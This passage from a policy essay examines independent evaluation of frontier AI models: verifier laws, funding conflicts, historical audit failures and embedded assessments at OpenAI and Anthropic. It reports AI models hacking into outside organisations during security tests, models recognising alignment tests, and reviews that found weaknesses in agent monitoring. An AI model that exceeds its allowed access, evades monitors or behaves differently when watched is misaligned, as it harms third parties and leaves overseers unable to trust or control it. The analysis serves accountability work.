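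The government could assign verifiers at random so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones. Scholl replies that this would remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. This objection is weaker than his others, because a regulator could run the planted-fault test that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose and assign more work to the verifiers that do best. Verifiers would then compete to please the regulator instead of the developer. The test would cost money and someone would have to design realistic faults, but it would let the regulator identify lenient verifiers before a disaster.

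Scholl also doubts that testing can stay out of politics. He writes that vaccines are safe, but that the facts haven't protected them from political attack. This is a fair warning about Freedman's promise, though it applies at least as much to government testers as to private ones.

### What California and other states have enacted

California enacted a system for designating verifiers in September 2026. Under SB 813, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Would-be verifiers must have the designation by 2028, but the law doesn't oblige any developer to use a verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register that AI auditors must join by 2029.

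These laws make it easier to find out who offers audits and whether the state recognises them. But an official designation under SB 813 is a judgement about the verifier, not about any model. A verifier can have good credentials and documented methods without a fixed rule for how much risk is too much. A register provides even less assurance, because customers can use it to confirm that an auditor exists but not to judge the quality of its past audits.

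Connecticut has gone further in setting a pass mark. A law it passed in May 2026 creates a pilot in which up to five approved verifiers will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. If the state's standards only repeat general aims such as "reasonable safety", the verifiers will have to supply the details themselves. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would leave even more to verifiers by letting them choose which risks to assess.

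The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. It would also ask a federal AI centre to develop standards and methods, so outside assessors might again start work before the standards are ready.

Another federal proposal, a discussion draft from June 2026, would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. One argument for some protection is that a small verifier couldn't afford to be sued over every harm caused by a model it had once tested. But the Paris court held TÜV Rheinland responsible for negligence, not for taking part in PIP's fraud, so a rule like the draft's would have protected it. Regulators may take years to notice a careless verifier, and the possibility of a lawsuit is one of the few other reasons for a verifier to be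 careful.

### When a verifier can't tell

Kalkar and colleagues propose that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, and they include a procedure for trying to get the evidence first. If the company objects to a verifier's request for information, it must offer an alternative, and an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision on whether that alternative is good enough. The final report separates what passed, what failed and what the verifier couldn't assess.

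Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely information, which hampered later audits. An auditor in that position can't tell whether the system worked. This can happen even if nobody hides anything, because an organisation that buys an AI system may not have the information that the developer holds.

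Kalkar and colleagues would limit every finding to one version of a system, in one setting and for a stated use, so a new version of the model would need a fresh review. This would stop a company from using one successful assessment to advertise all its products, but it would require a lot of work, since developers may update a model several times a year. Kalkar and colleagues would also require a short public statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limitations. In the invented case of the retained auditor, this rule would have made it harder to publish a report without its main result.

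The effect of "insufficient evidence" depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under Annex VII, a notified body issues a certificate only if the system complies, so a provider that can't supply enough evidence shouldn't get one, and without one it can't sell the system. In California, a developer can sell its model without verification, so one that expects a verifier to find its evidence insufficient has little reason to apply.

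## Evaluators chosen or paid by the developer

Most outsiders who test leading models have no licence or legal right to do so, and depend on a developer to invite or hire them. Some people mistook early tests of this kind for oversight, so METR stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because those tests were informal pilots.

An evaluator can follow every independence rule that applies to it and report exactly what it measured, yet still depend on the developer for income, computing power or access to the next model.

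### How a commercial tie can change an honest verdict

The developer's choice of evaluator can affect the result even if the evaluator earns nothing. Suppose a model's true rate of compliance with dangerous requests is 7%, and five firms could test it. They all work honestly, but they word their requests differently and disagree about what counts as help, so their results follow a bell curve around 7% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of five such results will average about 4.7%, which is below a 5% limit. A developer that knows from experience which firm is the most lenient can hire that one. With only two firms, the lower result would average 5.9%, which is above the limit. A bigger market for evaluators, which many people in the field want, would therefore make it easier for developers to find a lenient one.

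A developer's fee can influence an evaluator's judgement calls. In the earlier example of the 5% promise, testers counted 14 failures in 200 requests. If five of the 14 are borderline and the evaluator gives its client the benefit of the doubt each time, the count falls to 9, or 4.5%, and the model passes. The evaluator may sincerely believe that each ruling is correct. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that research on financial audits has found that such incentives systematically tilt results towards what managers want.

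The prospect of repeat business can matter more than the fee for one test. An evaluator that charges $500,000 a year and expects to keep a client for five years risks $2.5 million if it upsets that client. It also has fewer potential replacements than an accountant would, because only a handful of companies build leading models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

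Some evaluators also have other business with the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership they had announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the partnership promotes businesses' use of Anthropic's tools, and that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict. An Accenture evaluator who reported a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product that colleagues recommend to customers, though nobody has shown that the partnership affected a finding.

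Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both if it challenged the accounts.

Free computing is a less obvious tie between evaluators and developers. METR disclosed that its use of AI companies' products without paying for all the computing, together with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It said that it otherwise takes no payment from these companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. The amount of free computing can also affect results directly, because an evaluator with a small token budget may underestimate how dangerous a model is.

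Many people with the skills to test AI models have worked at AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. An evaluator whose savings depend on a successful release might repeat a test that gave a bad result, in case there was an error, but accept a good result the first time. This uneven checking favours the developer even if every test is sound. Evaluators may also hope to work for the developer later, and might unconsciously avoid awkward lines of inquiry as a result.

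Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator that fears this may avoid topics that could provoke the developer, and its reports will omit those topics without stating anything false.

Developers can also limit an evaluator's time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Suppose a team finds serious flaws at random, on average one every ten working days. It has a 67% chance of finding none in four days, but only a 14% chance in 20 days. In both cases the team could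 truthfully report that it found no serious flaws, and a reader who didn't know the schedule would give that report too much weight.

Evaluators do have a reason to resist these pressures. A developer hires an outsider partly because the public won't take the company's own word, and an evaluator known for leniency can't offer that credibility. Dependence doesn't always silence an evaluator. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 often showed signs of recognising an alignment test, and OpenAI itself publicised the finding, though it reflected poorly on the model. But outsiders see only the unfavourable findings that are published, and can't tell how many others an evaluator softened or never looked for.

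### What the rules count as independent

Developers' policies usually let them decide whether to use outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise of evaluations by external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI's promise to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Several rules imposed from outside go further, but most still let the developer choose its evaluator.

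| Rule | Legal force | Who appoints the evaluator | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard for evaluators | Normally the developer | Disclosure of test conditions and conflicts of interest |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act | The developer | Evaluators must be qualified, external and independent, with two exceptions |
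| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | The audit must be independent |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | The developer | An external auditor or evaluator should assess safety practices |
| US rules for auditing listed companies | Law | Independent directors of the audited company | Limits on other business, shareholdings and tenure, plus public inspections |

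AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" and includes a list of questions for evaluators to answer about each test. The public knows that SecureBio's test lasted four days because SecureBio answered those questions. Its disclosure also noted that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Readers could therefore see how short the test was, but the standard couldn't make OpenAI allow more time.

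Appendix 3.5 of the EU's code for general-purpose AI requires the code's signatories to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the code's assessment process. The second applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

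Both exceptions are sensible, since testing a slightly weaker version of a familiar model would waste scarce expertise, and a company can't hire an evaluator that doesn't exist. But the developer is the first to judge whether either exception applies, and it has an interest in concluding that its new model is as safe as the old one. A developer can easily reach that conclusion, as Google did with Deep Think when it argued that an existing evaluation still covered an improved system.

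Under SB 315 a large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", so the company chooses its own auditor. The audit covers compliance with the section that requires a safety framework, which is different from testing the model. An auditor could correctly find that a developer had published and followed its framework without learning whether the model helps people make weapons.

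Six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but a company that ignored it would face criticism but no legal penalty.

US financial-audit rules are stricter because Congress rewrote them after Enron. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company still pays its auditor, but independent members of its board must hire and supervise the firm. The law bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and makes the partner in charge hand over after five years. Other federal rules bar auditors from holding shares in a client, accepting fees that depend on the result, or having a direct business relationship with the client beyond ordinary purchases. A financial auditor that ran a joint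 business group with a client, as Accenture does with Anthropic, couldn't audit that client. A public board inspects the audit firms.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on auditors chosen by the companies they audit comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator.

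*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers conducted with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants no longer chose their own. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from separate institutions then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

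Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report to the regulator.

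This is strong evidence that changing an auditor's incentives can change both the verdict and the audited company's behaviour. It doesn't show how much the source of the fee mattered, because random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses were combined. The repeat measurements might have improved reporting even if the plants had kept paying.

AI evaluation resembles the old system in Gujarat because the company under test usually picks the tester, but the measurements are very different. Dust emissions there had a legal limit, and a second engineer could check a reading with the same equipment. AI evaluators often have no fixed limit to test against, and two honest teams can get different results because one used better tools or had a bigger budget, so a repeat test wouldn't expose a false report as clearly. Nobody has documented misreporting on Gujarat's scale among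 AI evaluators, many of which are non-profits with public reputations to protect. It would be wrong to apply the 7% and 59% figures to them.

The finding about firms that worked under both systems applies better to AI evaluation. If the same firm can be honest or dishonest depending on who chooses, pays and checks it, an evaluator's good record under one arrangement is limited evidence of how it will behave under another.

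Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators. There are too few leading developers to divide into two groups, but researchers could randomise the tests instead. They could plant known faults in a set of models, let developers choose the evaluators for a random half, and assign evaluators to the rest by lot. The difference in how many faults the two groups of evaluators reported would directly measure the effect of the developer's choice.

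### Credit ratings before the 2008 crash

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Of the two largest, Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came from bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring higher fees. Nobody assigned the payment systems at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. But it isolates the source of payment better,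 because the agencies didn't also introduce random checks or bonuses, as the Gujarat experiment did.

The consequences were much worse once agencies rated complicated bundles of mortgages. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission blamed pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings, but also flawed computer models and a lack of staff. An agency not paid by the banks might have made many of the same mistakes if it had used the same models.

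Scholl notes that the US government had certified the agencies and that the agencies expected any penalty to come many years later. AI evaluators face similar timing. An evaluator could lose its next contract over a strict report, while any accident that a lenient report might help to cause would come years later, if at all.

In some ways the rating agencies are a closer match for AI evaluators than Gujarat's auditors were. The agencies depended on a few large clients, rated new products with little history, and used models that left room for judgement. But an agency often earned its full fee only if the bank accepted its rating, which gave it a direct financial reason to be generous that an AI evaluator with a fixed fee, or none, doesn't have. Many buyers could also legally hold a bond only if it had a top rating, whereas few developers yet need an outsider's approval to release a model.

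### OpenAI and FrontierMath

An early dispute over a hidden funder of an AI evaluation concerned a test of mathematics, not safety. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed in a note added to its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

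Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying for their problems. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them.

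Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the public model was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

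The case therefore shows a conflict of interest and a late disclosure, but it does not show that the score was false. The secrecy still did harm, because readers who saw the 25% in December had no reason to ask whether the company reporting it also had the answers. The same question would arise for a safety benchmark if an AI developer paid for it and could see the test items in advance.

### One contractor and four developers

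Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv, tests models' hacking skills for leading developers before release. In 2026 one of its test environments was connected to the internet by mistake, and models from four developers entered the systems of real organisations. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular described all these breaches as the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face that month was a separate incident.

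| Developer | Date the case became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI | 4 August | OpenAI announced it |
| Meta | 5 August | Meta confirmed it after a report in The Information |
| Google | 18 September | Google confirmed it after a report in *The Wall Street Journal* |

Anthropic had found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Hamit (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full account once it had the facts. Meta confirmed the breach only after The Information had reported it, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*.

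Google's model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google told The Guardian that it hadn't felt it needed to disclose this publicly because the model did no damage (*Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). It also said that the model stopped in each case and that it had made sure the three companies knew. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, told Axios that Irregular had changed its testing processes (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

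Google's reply is partly convincing, since the affected companies had the most urgent need to know. But Google itself decided whether its own model's conduct was harmless enough to keep private. For six weeks after Meta's statement, politicians and journalists who were discussing how AI companies run dangerous tests did not know that a fourth developer was involved.

On 7 August, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. Irregular answered that its investigation was continuing and that it couldn't go into details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). By its later account, it had already notified Google. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company said it had timed its report to follow public comments from all the relevant customers, out of respect for their processes.

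This is a normal way for a security contractor to treat clients, and breaking one client's confidence could have driven all of them away. The practice also let each developer decide when the public would hear about a fault in Irregular's own tests. Irregular and Google both had something to lose from publicity, so neither had much reason to press the other to disclose.

A publication deadline in the contract could solve this. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The Google case became public after about seven weeks, so a 90-day deadline wouldn't have revealed it sooner, but the public wouldn't have had to depend on a newspaper to find out.

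Irregular attributed the error to human oversight and said it had fixed the problem before the first announcement. It said models went astray in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, which made the fault hard to notice. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish its tests. A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on how the tests should run. Outsiders can't determine who was most at fault. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that Irregular's account contained no dates or criteria for checking its improvements, and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

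The procedure was clearly broken, but no one has shown that any verdict was wrong. So few runs were affected that the overall scores for hacking ability may have barely changed. The cases better illustrate the risk of relying on one contractor, since all four developers used the same outside evaluator and one mistake affected them all.

Freedman and Hadfield argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (August 2026) that the public knew about that summer's breaches only because the companies had chosen to report them. That was true of Anthropic but less so of Meta, which was responding to a news report. The Google case, which emerged a month later, supports their wider argument better than their own examples do, since Google had chosen not to tell the public. Freedman also has an interest in the remedy they propose, because his organisation, Fathom, helped draft the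 FRONTIER Act, which would license verifiers.

### How evaluators pay for their work

METR relies on donations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in all of 2024. According to CNBC, METR also said that OpenAI didn't pay for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR could therefore lose OpenAI's goodwill without losing its main income, but it would still need OpenAI's permission to examine the company's unreleased models.

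Philanthropic funding can bias an evaluator in the opposite direction from a developer's fee. Many people who fund AI safety work do so because they expect AI to be dangerous, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing wrong might struggle to interest them. METR corrected its estimate for GPT-5.4 downward, which is some evidence against such a bias because the correction made the model look less capable.

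Apollo Research also began with philanthropic support. It launched in 2023 as a project under the legal umbrella of Rethink Priorities, a research charity. It has since tested models for several developers. In November 2026 it was one of four organisations that signed agreements to assess models inside OpenAI, as the blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

For-profit evaluators can raise money from investors. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform tasks from particular industries, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investment lets a young company turn down bad contracts for a while, but its investors will eventually want revenue. An evaluator of leading models has few potential customers besides the developers and the businesses that buy from them.

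Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. It justified this by citing the work's importance and urgency, and acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. It wrote that the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits that would use their own funds. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that organisations working inside a developer shouldn't have other significant business with it. Accenture wouldn't meet that condition even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

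### Changing who chooses and who pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would then select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they calculated in 2025 would be about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more. Even $10 million could pay for several audits a year, so cost isn't a strong objection.

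Control of the fund is a harder problem. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could start the fund and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then run it, with advice from industry and civil society. If contributions remained voluntary, a company could threaten to leave after a bad report, and the fund's managers would worry about losing its money, as an evaluator with one big client does. A compulsory levy would avoid that. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate the organisation that pays from the one that evaluates, and they treat collecting the money, dividing it up and selecting the verifiers as separate tasks.

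Pooling the money would do little if developers could still choose their evaluators. Even if five firms all received the same fee from the fund, the developer could hire the one most likely to report 4.7%. Random assignment would bring the expected result back to 7%, though any single draw could still produce a lenient firm. Evaluators would also have to be matched to their expertise, so that a biology laboratory wasn't assigned to test a model's hacking skills. In some specialities there may be only one or two qualified firms, so random assignment would make little difference.

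The Gujarat study supports the whole package more than any one part of it. Copying the package for AI would also mean paying a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of tests. This might be the easiest part to introduce, because a developer could agree to it without giving up its preferred evaluator. The second evaluator would need the same version of the model, the same tools and the same budget, or a difference in results would not show that the first evaluation was wrong.

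Rotating evaluators limits how comfortable they can become with one client. Koivula and Tlaie propose replacing an evaluator after a set period, as UK rules require for auditors of listed companies. A successor might notice what the previous evaluator missed, which gives the first one a reason to be thorough. But some knowledge of the company's systems is lost with each change. There are also few evaluators to choose from, and METR, one of the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. An evaluator that leaves one developer may therefore expect to return later and still have a reason to please it.

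Brundage and colleagues would apply waiting periods to people as well, so that an auditor couldn't move straight to a job at a company they had audited, and an employee couldn't move straight to auditing their former company. They also want standard contract terms, to make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. In a field this small, though, waiting periods would keep some of the best-qualified people from work they could do.

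Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the one current standards rely on most. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators should at least disclose potential conflicts of interest. Earlier disclosure would have helped readers of the FrontierMath results, and METR's statement about free computing lets readers judge a tie they couldn't otherwise have seen.

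People who know about a conflict of interest don't necessarily correct for it well. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't lower their guesses enough to compensate. Professional readers of safety reports may do better, but even they have no formula for adjusting an evaluator's score when they learn that it received free credits.

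None of these remedies gives an evaluator the right to test a model. Even if a fund pays for 20 days of work and a lottery chooses the evaluator, a developer that dislikes the choice could still allow only four days of testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they should be.

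## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let a few evaluators work inside their offices. In what Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator gets roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee who does similar work.

Such access matters because developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. A tester outside the company can't see what those AI agents have permission to do, or whether anyone responds when one of them triggers an alarm. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production, but the law gives them a right of entry. An AI developer decides whom to admit and on what terms, so an embedded assessor is still a retained auditor, though it may see much more than an outside tester.

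### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. The review found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester working from outside would probably have missed it.

METR doesn't charge AI companies, so it had no fee to lose by reporting what it found. The review is good evidence that an assessor invited in by the developer can find faults and publish them. But Anthropic could fix these faults and had good reason to want to know about them. The arrangement would face a much harder test if an assessor concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

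One person also couldn't cover much in three weeks. If the METR employee had found nothing, readers would have learned little about the parts of the monitoring system outside the review.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR returned to this kind of work after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated how the agents had behaved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had only two days on site at first, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the work.

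The three investigators had six days, which gave them at most 18 working days between them. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They asked OpenAI how it had assembled the records it gave them, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when they found limitations in the first. This is an advantage of being on site, because an evaluator who is emailed a fixed set of files has fewer chances to notice what is missing.

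The investigators had far too many transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

False alarms are easier to catch than missed attacks, because a person can check a transcript that the AI agent flags but has no reason to open one that it doesn't. The investigation is therefore better evidence for the conduct it documented than for the absence of anything else. Mother Jones fairly remarks that it was "not exactly a complete study", although the investigators had disclosed most of the limitations themselves.

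### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story from October, reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises".

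METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the monitoring and in the limits on what agents could do. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes. The findings became public on 22 October but described the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI had been expanding that system during the review.

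OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose independently what it redacted. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed a technical detail that would help an attacker or a finding that embarrassed the company.

OpenAI had kept even tighter control over an earlier evaluation that METR did from outside the company. In a note on its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR was right to disclose this, but the requirement gave a team whose job includes protecting OpenAI's reputation a veto over an outside evaluator's account of OpenAI's model.

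### The September pledges

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to admit embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. He argued that they were key to verifying whether developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access".

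Neither phrase defines the access precisely. Ordinary employees can't open every file in a company, so "employee-like" could mean the access of a senior safety researcher or of a new recruit. Charnock et al. suggest giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Under either interpretation, assessors could normally talk to staff without asking permission first.

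Anthropic soon named Accenture as its first partner. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would be able to watch models develop during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to employees.

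That description is close to what Amodei promised, but Anthropic called the partnership a step towards the commitment and said that many details of how embedded evaluation would work were undecided. It also noted that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. So as of 18 September, Anthropic did not yet have settled rules that would let outsiders judge the partner's independence.

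The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This money could ease the shortage of evaluators, but it also adds to the business ties between Anthropic and Accenture. Accenture would have a lot to lose if a harsh report ended the relationship.

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix findings before publication. This makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a model deceives its developers, since publishing it wouldn't help anyone attack OpenAI and the fix could take months.

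### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

OpenAI promised the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). METR will study a reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

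| Assessor | Question | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect this? | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its tests and monitors may have missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
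| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about faults that arise in training? | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

Apollo and Transluce disclosed the terms of their agreements in detail. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and accounts by Mother Jones, the blogger Zvi and UA.News (*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

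| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Interviews | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Support from OpenAI | Tools and computing | Computing, devices and workspace, but no fee |
| What OpenAI can ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
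| Public reports | Two, with methods, conclusions and limitations | One, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some vetting is reasonable, since these people will see valuable secrets. But a company could use the same power to exclude a critic, because "conflict of interest" can be interpreted broadly.

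METR's assessment covers only one training run, which OpenAI selected, but METR can set its own priorities and repeatedly revise its searches and experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire's agreement looks the least like an audit. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the findings, which they will use to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an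 independent assessor to evaluate a company that might one day buy it.

### What Apollo can and can't publish

Apollo writes its reports under two restrictions, one on confidential evidence and one on what employees say. It negotiated the right to explain to readers how both affect its work.

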